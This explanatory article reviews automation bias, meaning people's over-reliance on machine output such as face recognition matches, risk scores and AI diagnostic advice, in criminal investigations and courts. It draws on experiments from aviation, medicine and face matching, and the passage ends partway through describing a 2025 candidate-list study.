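# Automation bias in investigators and judges who review AI-produced evidence and leads

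## What automation bias is and where machine output enters a criminal case

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to one's own judgement or other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. It matters to criminal justice because police search photographs with face recognition software, judges consult statistical ratings of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and software sorts evidence and drafts reports. In most of these uses a person makes the final decision, but that person may pass on the machine's mistakes instead of catching them.

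The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias, in the usual wording, as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ..." (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output. New York police may have made one in April 2025, when they arrested a man after a face search. By his account in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. A detective makes one by dropping a promising suspect because a face search did not find him, when the police had no photograph of him on file.

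Automation complacency is a related problem in which people check a machine too little because it usually works. An operator is complacent if she has forty searches to finish before the end of a shift and just glances at the top face on each list because the top face has been a good match all week. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to having other tasks that compete with the machine for a person's attention. Automation bias can occur even when people check properly. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Requiring people to open a file therefore won't necessarily make them weigh its contents.

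Contextual bias, unlike automation bias, comes from case information that is irrelevant to the judgement being made. It would exist without any machine, but the irrelevant information often appears on the same screen as the machine's output. Some face search systems display each candidate's arrest history beside the photograph. A robbery record, rather than the machine's ranking, may then lead an operator to choose one man over another who looks more like the robber.

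The software also makes errors of its own. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests reports that the system used to search the UK's Police National Database returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was on file. In some circumstances, however, it was more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes higher false positive rates for black and Asian faces in 2025 tests of a widely used system. These figures don't measure how people use the software's output. A very accurate system can make people review that output less carefully, because they rarely see an error and so have little reason to look for one.

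### One face match, from camera to courtroom

The example here is an imaginary robbery in a New York shop with a camera over the till and a cashier who saw the robber's face. The police steps follow the New York City Police Department's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). Clare Garvie, a researcher who advises defence lawyers on face searches, described a similar series of steps in a 2021 affidavit and identified where they can go wrong.

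The detective collects the footage and picks out stills of the robber's face. Nobody has used a machine yet, and the detective has the whole video, the robber's height against the door frame, the clothes, the walk and the cashier's description, which is more than almost anyone later in the case will have. The search request need only contain the stills and a case number. A specialist operator chooses one still as the probe image, the picture of an unknown person that the software will compare with photographs on file. The operator can judge by eye whether the still shows enough of the face to be worth searching, and may crop, rotate or brighten it. NYPD forbids edits that change the face itself. Garvie lists edits of this kind that police make, including pasting in another person's open eyes, mirroring half a face to complete it, and substituting a celebrity lookalike when the picture is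 too poor to produce a match.

The software turns the face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates on file, and gives each pair a similarity score. The NYPD normally searches only arrest and parole photographs. British police search about 19 million custody images and run some 25,000 searches a month. No one makes a judgment during the search itself, but the choice of database limits whom it can find. If the robber is not in the database, every face returned is the wrong one. Garvie warns that such a search can still produce a long list with high scores, and the operator cannot tell from the list alone that the robber is missing.

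The operator next sees the candidate list, which ranks the possible matches by score. It may run to a few hundred faces, with or without the scores. A score of 99% means that the software rates the two faces as very similar, not that there is a 99% chance they belong to the same person. The Home Office's figure of over 99% is easy to misread in the same way. It is the chance that the right person appears in the results if that person is on file. On a list of fifty different people, at least forty-nine are wrong even when the search has worked perfectly. Rank can be a poor guide too. Garvie cites police documents on a suspect who ranked 319th on the list and whom officers eventually charged.

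The operator now has to choose one candidate or none, and can compare features such as ears, hairline, scars and tattoos in the two photographs without the software's help. This is hard with strangers' faces, and Garvie notes that untrained analysts do it badly regardless of experience. A working group drawn largely from law enforcement recommends at least six months of full-time mentored training for people who produce leads, but at the time of the affidavit agencies were not required to provide it. At NYPD, other operators then review the choice and a supervisor approves it. They can compare the photographs themselves, but they start with a candidate whom the software listed and a colleague chose.

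If the supervisor agrees, the detective receives a "possible match report". It includes the probe image and a notice that the match does not by itself establish probable cause, the standard of suspicion that American police must meet before an arrest. The match is an investigative lead, which justifies only further enquiry. NYPD does not list the other candidates or their scores among the report's contents, so the detective may see only one of the hundreds of faces the operator saw. But the detective can check nearly everything that matters, including where the man was at the time of the robbery, how tall he is, and whether his phone records, his employer or the shop's other cameras put him somewhere else.

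This is probably the most important check in the chain, but it has few detailed rules. Garvie found that most agencies do not define how much further investigation is enough. The NYPD maintains that it has never arrested anyone solely on a face recognition result. Garvie (2023), writing in a magazine for defence lawyers, counters that matches are leads "only on paper" and have in many cases been the main or only evidence of identity. Both can be true, because adding any other evidence, however weak, means that an arrest was not based "solely" on the match. The sequence is much the same in Britain, where a trained operator passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reassures readers that officers and operators always make the decisions, but this does not rule out automation bias, which can only occur where a person decides.

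Suppose the detective puts the suspect's photograph in a lineup and the cashier picks it out. The cashier's memory is independent of the software, but the identification is weaker support than it seems, because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the robber, and a witness can easily mistake an innocent man who looks like the robber for him. Police can weaken the test further by showing only that photograph, or by telling the witness that it came from a face search or what its match score was. Garvie has also seen officers ask for an identification from someone who never saw the crime, which adds no evidence.

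A judge who receives a warrant application sees a sworn written account and can test it only by asking questions, such as what else connects the suspect to the crime, or asking to see the photographs that were compared. The criminal complaint in the case for which Garvie wrote her affidavit suggests how little such a document may contain. The detective had compared two photographs, knowing that a search had already returned the defendant as a possible match. The complaint gave no information on the quality of the probe image, any editing, the officers' training, the candidate list, the defendant's place on it or the scores. Besides the match, it offered little except a similar baseball cap in a backpack. It mentioned no photo lineup, although there were eyewitnesses.

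The prosecutor deciding on charges sees the case file, which under NYPD policy should include the face search results. A prosecutor can watch the video, speak to the cashier and send the detective back for phone records. The defence receives the face search material through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and can ask for the rest of the candidate list or look for an alibi. At the hearing, the judge hears both sides and can examine the photographs and question how the police ran the lineup. But by then the prosecution's case may rest on the cashier, with the match playing little part or not mentioned at all. A judge who believes a confident witness is not showing automation bias, even if the mistake began with the software. An error can therefore persist through a whole case even if only one person trusted the machine too much.

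Machine output also enters a case through triage, generated reports and risk scores. Triage, the automated sorting of evidence or reports, comes early, when software determines which messages on a seized phone an investigator reads first, or at all. The typical risk is an omission error, and the only way to check for one is to read some of what the software passed over. Generated reports enter when an officer writes up an incident. The officer can compare a draft with the recording and with memory, but the prosecutor and judge who read it later have only the recording, if they ask for it. Risk scores are statistical ratings of how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or be harmed again. Police use them when deciding whom to protect, and judges use them when deciding on bail or sentence. A judge can check the criminal record behind a score, but nobody can check the prediction when the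 decision is made, because the predicted event has not happened yet.

### Measuring over-reliance

People accept wrong matches without any help from software, because some strangers look alike. A count of the errors they make with a machine therefore overstates the machine's influence. The useful quantity is a difference:

*over-reliance = share of wrong answers accepted when the machine proposes them − share of the same wrong answers accepted unaided*

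In a hypothetical experiment, reviewers see 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different people. Working unaided, they accept 20 pairs as the same person. A comparable group sees the same pairs labeled "match found by software" and accepts 35. The label raises the error rate by 15 percentage points, and the other 20 errors are due to the difficulty of comparing the faces.

Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one dangerous drug. Without the software, the students wrongly withheld a safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios. When the software raised a false alarm about a safe drug, they withheld it in 64.3%, a commission effect of 56.9 percentage points. They missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios without the software and in 77.8% when the software failed to flag it, an omission effect of 28.7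 points. The students had a reliable drug reference available, and the researchers had told them to double-check the alerts against it.

The difference alone doesn't show that people give a tool more weight than it deserves, because relying on a good tool is often sensible. In the same experiment, the students missed the dangerous drug in only 8.3% of scenarios when the alerts were correct. Suppose the label in the photograph example also raises acceptance of true matches from 80% to 95%. In a batch of 900 true matches and 100 wrong ones, unaided reviewers reject 180 true matches and accept 20 wrong ones, for a total of 200 mistakes. With the label, they reject 45 true matches and accept 35 wrong ones, for a total of 80. The label prevents 135 missed matches but adds 15 false ones. It does more harm than good if accepting a false match is more than nine times as bad as missing a true one,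 which may well be the case in a criminal investigation or trial.

Agencies tend to have a much cruder measure, the rate at which their staff agree with the machine. That rate proves very little, because reviewers who perform very differently can have the same one. If a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, one reviewer might accept all the correct outputs and reject all 50 wrong ones, while another accepts all 50 wrong ones and rejects 50 correct ones. Both agree with the tool 95% of the time and override it, meaning they depart from its recommendation, 5% of the time, but only the first catches any of its errors. Telling them apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Attributing the second reviewer's mistakes to the machine also requires knowing what that reviewer would have decided without it.

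An alibi or another person's confession sometimes shows that a face match was wrong. It is harder to show that a judge's decision was wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, which it defines as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask how anyone could prove that this bias had occurred. A single decision will rarely be enough evidence. No standard outside the legal process establishes that a judicial decision was correct, since a legal procedure can be tested only by another legal procedure. Researchers can often find out whether a risk score changed a judge's decision, but to tell whether it moved the decision in the wrong direction, they also have to assume something about what the right decision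 was.

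## Experiments in aviation, medicine and other work outside the justice system

### Students on a flight simulator

The founding experiment on automation bias, reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press, but it gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The researchers had told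 these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one of them followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

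Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it, 88.67 against 83.68. The 1999 abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that depends on which events are counted. Skitka's figures imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. An agency that looked only at total accuracy would have been right to buy the aid, but would not have known that its staff were now missing things they used to catch.

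Users of the aid guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain the result. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention. People skip independent checks most when they are under mental load, according to the summary of that review in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on language models. On this account, looking at a gauge uses attention that the joystick also needs, and if the aid is usually right, looking at the gauge seems like the easiest thing to give up. Someone can skip the gauge for this reason even while knowing that the aid makes mistakes. The account also applies to people who look at the gauge but don't take in what it shows.

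Skitka's tracking results fit the attention account less well. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, though they should have done better if they were saving attention for the joystick. They also found the task just as hard. Perhaps they stopped watching the gauges without using the spare attention.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Much of the later evidence comes from medicine, where further tests can often show which judgement was right. Goddard and colleagues reviewed it systematically in 2012, concentrating on software that advises clinicians. They documented how often automation bias occurs and what affects it, and concluded that relying too much on such advice can lead people to make wrong judgements. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of patients' heart traces that software had wrongly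 read as showing an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

The most widely cited recent experiment is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which records how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

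| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so these figures don't measure over-reliance. Part of the gap between accuracy with right and wrong suggestions comes from the right ones helping, and the images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. If inexperienced readers would have rated 65% of those images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 45 percentage points, not 60. The comparison between groups is more useful. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as the others when the suggestion was right and much better when it was wrong, but even they got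 most of the images with wrong suggestions wrong.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small 2026 study that supplies the missing baseline, readers' performance without AI. Ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, and for slightly shorter periods, than without the tool. This is some direct support for the attention account, although the differences in gaze were tiny compared with the drop in detection.

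False alarms had no such effect. The readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy images that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they worked alone. But false alarms about safe drugs misled the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study more than missing alarms did. A likely reason is that a mark on an image shows a radiologist exactly where to look, and she can use her training to dismiss it, while a student who sees an alert about an unfamiliar drug has to look something up. If so, commission errors should depend heavily on how easily the reviewer can check the claim. Omission errors are harder to prevent in either setting, because an absent warning gives the reviewer nothing to check.

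### Language models

The effect persists with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. As with the mammograms, the comparison is between flawed and good advice, not between flawed advice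 and none.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that used ChatGPT-5.1 and gave all 72 physicians flawed advice on half the cases, so it cannot measure how much the flawed advice lowered their scores. Physicians who also saw ratings of the advice's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, so the errors were presumably still lowering the scores of the second group.

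Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a model's natural mistakes instead of planted ones. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw the answer of a model that cited medical sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 31 of these the physician kept the right answer. Chanda and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians relied on the model selectively rather than always deferring to it, which seems fair.

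When the physicians judged that none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the study did not assign physicians to see good or bad citations, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously. The result is still worrying for any tool that links its claims to documents in a file, because the physicians had opened the sources and considered them, as a careful reviewer should.

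Some studies report much lower rates, mostly because they use a larger denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include all the assessments in which the advice was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Calculated the same way, the rate in the skin disease study was 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%, even though physicians switched to a wrong answer in about a third of the cases where they were initially right and the model was wrong. The lower rate is a better guide to the total harm a tool does, but the higher rate is needed to judge whether human review will catch the tool's errors.

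In studies that also tested people without the aid, wrong or missing advice raised the error rate by roughly 30 to 60 percentage points on the affected cases. These include the flight simulator, prescribing software and 2026 mammogram studies. So current AI has not eliminated the problem, but there is no good evidence that it has made it worse.

### People and AI combined

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, ask whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They use a standardised measure called Hedges' g:

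*g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

A g of 0.5 means the average person with AI does better than about 69% of the comparison group, if scores follow a bell curve.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost all of them different from those in the first analysis. The pattern was the same (g = 0.53 and −0.35). The second value is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, those from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked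 only small samples of that work.

A combination of person and AI can score below the AI alone because people accept its mistakes or because they reject its correct answers, so the negative values do not measure the size of automation bias. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. People apparently knew enough about birds to tell when the AI was wrong, but not enough about hotel reviews, where their own answers were close to guesses.

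The same held across the 2024 experiments. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). This is a problem for the usual argument that a human reviewer will catch the mistakes of a very accurate machine. The more the machine outperforms the reviewer, the less reason there is to expect the reviewer's overrides to be right. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, as in police face searches and bail hearings.

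### What raises and lowers the effect

**Workload.** Mental load makes people skip checks, but time pressure alone may instead make their errors larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned experts' correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without a time limit, but their estimates were further from the truth under the limit. Giving reviewers more time may therefore make their errors smaller without making them much more independent of the advice.

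Skitka's evidence on whether people check a machine less when it rarely fails is hard to interpret. In the correlations, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, but the accompanying text contradicts this. Even if the correlations are right, checking may have caused the low opinion of the aid, because students who checked would have noticed more of its failures.

**Difficulty.** When a task is hard, as with the hotel reviews, people have little to check the machine's answer against. Automation bias also occurs on easy tasks, as it did with Skitka's students, who only had to read a gauge.

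Experienced people are less prone to automation bias, but they are not immune. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable. The protection probably comes from skill at the task itself, since 20 hours of instruction about AI did not prevent the losses in Pakistan.

**Accountability.** Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some they would have to answer for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Pilots were also likely to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. If investigators do the same, an officer's honest testimony that he checked a match is weaker evidence than it seems.

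An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, cites a study in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw. It also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

### When these results should carry over to police and courts

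The participants in these experiments were not deciding whether to arrest or detain someone. Whether the results apply to people who make those decisions depends on four conditions, which vary considerably between stages of a case.

The most important factor is whether the reviewer has evidence independent of the machine. All the experiments gave people some, and many still followed the machine, so such evidence is necessary but far from sufficient. Detectives are well placed to get it, while a face search operator or a judge reading a warrant application has much less. A judge with a risk score can consult the defendant's record, but the software may have calculated the score from that same record, in which case agreement between the two is little evidence that the score is right. Courts have one advantage over cockpits and clinics because a defence lawyer has a professional duty to look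 for the mistake. That helps only if the lawyer learns that a machine was involved and has the means to investigate.

Reviewers also need time to use the evidence they have. A detective with a serious case may have weeks, though other cases compete for that time. Judges at bail hearings often have minutes. The experiments suggest that time matters most when another task competes for the reviewer's attention, as is normal in a busy police unit or a court with a full list.

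Police and courts are weakest at learning of their mistakes. A radiologist who misses a cancer may hear about it when the patient returns with symptoms. An operator who approves a wrong match may hear about it if the suspect has a solid alibi, but probably won't if prosecutors drop the case for some other reason or the suspect pleads guilty. An operator who rejects a correct match will almost never find out. Judges may well learn that someone they released went on to commit a crime, but they can't learn that someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble. This experience could make a judge more cautious about release without making her any better at spotting a bad risk score.

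Reviewers need to encounter errors often enough to stay alert. The flight aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms and half the cases in Pakistan. Participants had many chances to become suspicious, so the experiments may understate automation bias with a machine that rarely fails. Face search operators do see errors constantly, because nearly every face on a candidate list is the wrong one. But they pass on only the candidates they believe are correct, so the people after them see a much smaller proportion of errors. Suppose a detective receives 20 approved matches a year and one in 50 is wrong. She will receive a wrong one about every two and a half years, and she may not recognise it.

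## Experiments on comparing faces and fingerprints

Most people can recognise a friend in almost any photograph but are poor at telling whether two photographs show the same stranger. Ordinary participants get 20–30% of such pairs wrong on average, even in good viewing conditions, according to *Verifying unfamiliar identities*, a 2022 paper on identity checks. It cites similar error rates among professionals who compare faces in passport control, policing and security.

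Years of experience don't reliably make people better at matching faces. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better than untrained people. German passport officers beat novices, but their scores tended to fall with time in the job, so their initial training may explain the advantage better than practice does. Two groups are consistently good: professional facial examiners, who make detailed comparisons for investigations and courts, and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces. Individuals within a group can also differ widely. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) cites a test in which passport officers scored anywhere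 from 57% to 95%.

### One pair of faces and a machine's answer

In the simplest experiments, a participant sees two photographs and the machine's answer, "same" or "different", and then decides whether the faces match. This is more like the task of a supervisor or detective who receives one approved match than that of an operator who chooses from a list.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, modelled the task on airport passport gates, where a member of staff oversees the software. They ran three experiments with 30 students in each. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed two different people. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels on the pairs were right, 20% were wrong and 20% read "unresolved". The unresolved pairs give a rough idea of how the students did without an answer.

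The researchers told the first group of students to ignore the labels. The students still did better on same-person pairs when the label was right (81% correct) than when it was wrong (72%). A second group heard that most labels were correct and that they should check each pair carefully. The labels seemed to influence this group more, although its accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs was not significantly lower than the first group's. When a pair showed two different people but was labelled "same", the second group was right only 48% of the time, against 69% for unresolved pairs. Mistaking two people for one is the most serious error in a criminal case, because it links an innocent person to the crime.

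The third group saw wrong labels only in the last 70 of its 210 pairs. For the first 70, the students learned after each answer whether they had been correct. In the last 70, their accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 points lower with a wrong label than with a right one, compared with 22 points lower in the second group. This tests more directly than Skitka's data could whether a machine's good record makes people check it less, and the result suggests that it does. But each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that last block, so the accuracy figure for such pairs depends on 30 judgements. Across all wrongly labelled pairs, the third group did significantly worse than the group told to ignore the labels, but not significantly worse than the group told to check them.

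*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) used a larger and more varied sample of 343 adults in Maryland, after exclusions. Each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw no labels, and the other two saw "same" or "different" labels, supposedly from a computer for one group and from a person for the other. Half the labels were wrong. Participants wrongly matched 19% of the pairs of different people with no label, 25% when the label was "same" and 17% when it was "different".

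The computer's labels and the person's labels had almost the same effect. The gap in false matches between "same" and "different" labels was 8.7 points for the computer and 8.3 for the person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). This apparent automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to lean towards any answer already given. If so, a police force that replaced its software with a human searcher would still have the problem, and so would a supervisor who reviews a colleague's choice.

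Howard and colleagues also asked whether the labels made people worse at seeing differences between faces or only more willing to call a pair a match. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates the two:

*sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*criterion (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and the false alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. People with higher sensitivity are better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, and people with a lower criterion need less resemblance to declare a match.

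Without labels, sensitivity was 1.39 and the criterion was 0.16. With "same" labels they were 1.24 and 0.05, and with "different" labels 1.38 and 0.27. The criterion differed clearly between the two labels, while the differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error. Howard and colleagues conclude that people examined the faces as well as before but needed less resemblance to accept a pair labelled "same". This is some evidence that divided attention, the leading explanation for the flight simulator results, does not explain the effect here. Attention plausibly matters less in this task because participants did not also have to hold a joystick steady, and the faces were directly in front of them.

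In five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, participants recruited online judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with a simulated system's answers. Control groups had no help in either half, so the researchers could allow for practice and tiredness. The simulated system's answers came from real software that had made no mistakes on these pairs, so the researchers reversed some of the answers to introduce errors. In most of the experiments, they did this for the pairs that were hardest for the software to classify.

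The table compares accuracy with and without a machine's answer, in percentage points, for the experiments that allow this comparison. The baseline is unresolved pairs for the students, the group that saw no labels for the Maryland volunteers, and the participants' own unaided scores, adjusted for the change in the control group, for the online experiment.

| Participants | Same person, right answer | Same person, wrong answer | Different people, right answer | Different people, wrong answer |
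|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students told to ignore labels | +5 | −4 | +6 | −2 |
| Students told to check labels | +11 | −8 | +1 | −21 |
| Maryland volunteers, human and computer labels | +2 | −4 | +2 | −6 |
| Online participants, system 97.6% accurate | +12 | −10 | +6 | −12 |

Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 2 to 21 points, compared with 30 to 60 points in the flight simulator, prescribing and mammogram studies. One likely reason is that everyone has an immediate impression of whether two faces match, while few people have one about whether two drugs interact. But people make so many mistakes with strangers' faces unaided that even a small drop in accuracy leaves them with a high error rate. The students who checked the labels accepted about half of the different-person pairs labelled "same" as matches, and they would have accepted nearly a third of them without the labels.

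In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, help from systems that were more than 90% accurate raised people's accuracy from about 75% to between 81% and 87%. Every group still did worse than the system alone, because participants overruled many of its correct answers and accepted wrong ones. Telling them exactly how accurate the system was made no significant difference.

Carragher and Hancock also tested a system that was right only 55% of the time. It did not change people's overall accuracy, even when they did not know how poor it was. The researchers suggest that people can partly sense how reliable a system is. That may be true, but this result doesn't show it, because overall accuracy would also have stayed the same if people had relied on the poor system as much as on a good one. In the first experiment, right answers raised accuracy by about 9 points on average and wrong ones lowered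 it by about 11. If people had followed the poor system to the same extent, these effects would have cancelled out (0.55 × 9 − 0.45 × 11 = 0).

In another of their experiments, the system made only errors that should have been easy to catch, on pairs that at least 89% of people judge correctly on their own. Accuracy on those pairs still fell when the system gave the wrong answer, although it fell further on difficult pairs. Similarly, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people followed the software more when masks made the faces harder to compare. Poor surveillance images may have the same effect.

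Randomly wrong labels, as in the student and Maryland experiments, probably make the reviewer's job look easier than it is, because real software tends to fail on pairs that people also find difficult. Carragher and Hancock compared the real software's similarity scores with the accuracy of 383 people and found a fairly strong correlation for same-person pairs (0.56) but a weak one for different people (−0.27). So a reviewer may have a better chance of catching a false match than of noticing a missed one, at least with good photographs.

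Two later studies used software without altering its answers. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, the system was right about all 160 pairs, and no participant did as well. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only a yes-or-no answer, but with only the yes-or-no answer they leaned towards "same" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Because the system never erred, this study can show that people reject good advice but not whether they accept bad advice.

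Only 10% of the pairs in that study showed different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at a border. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work by Papesh and Goldinger, who found that people missed nearly half of the mismatches when these made up 10% of pairs, compared with a quarter when mismatches made up half. Police supervisors and detectives may also miss mismatches, because few of the approved matches they receive are wrong.

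Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used software with natural errors. It was about 93% accurate, but it made 11 of its 14 mistakes on the 100 pairs of Arab faces and the other three on the 100 pairs of white faces. Participants generally did better with its help, although they often failed to reject its wrong answers. The group did not outperform the software alone, but some individuals did. Similarity scores slightly improved overall performance and made people more certain, but did not help them reject the software's mistakes.

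All these experiments showed people the machine's answer before they gave their own. Combining answers that a person and a machine have reached separately can work much better. In Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), researchers report that combining one professional examiner's judgement with the leading algorithm's gave perfect results on their test, better than either alone. The examiners were specialists, so this isn't a fair comparison with the other studies, but it suggests that people have something to add when the machine hasn't influenced them first.

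### Choosing from a candidate list

An operator with a candidate list has a harder task than someone with a single pair of faces, because the software has searched a large database for people who resemble the suspect. White and colleagues tested this in 2015 with commercial software that returned the eight most similar faces for each search. Carragher and Hancock report that participants picked out the right person in only 45% of the lists that contained him. When he was absent, they rejected the whole list only 45% of the time and otherwise chose an innocent person. Both students and passport staff who used such software every day were wrong on more than half the lists. Professional facial examiners do better on simulated searches, but their error rate still averages around 30%.

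The length of the list matters as well. Heyer and colleagues found in 2018 that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the number of candidates grew. Simple probability is one reason. If a reviewer has a chance *p* of wrongly accepting any one innocent candidate, and each judgement is independent, then for a list of *n* innocent people:

*chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

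If each face has a 2% chance of being falsely matched, the chance of at least one false match is 18% for a list of 10 and 64% for a list of 50. The true increase should be slower, because candidates further down the list look less like the suspect and an operator usually chooses only one. But a shorter list may leave out the right person.

Lookalikes are hard to tell apart whether a person or a machine selected them. To isolate automation bias, researchers therefore need to keep the faces the same while changing what people learn about the machine's opinion. Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), from Towson University in Maryland, attempts this.

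The researchers recruited 149 American adults online, without selecting for experience with faces. In each of two simulated searches, participants compared a real surveillance picture of a suspect with three candidates, rated how similar each one looked on a scale from 1 to 7, and chose one as the perpetrator or answered "none of them". The researchers had found all the candidates through reverse image searches, and they were presumably innocent, so every answer except "none of them" was a mistake.

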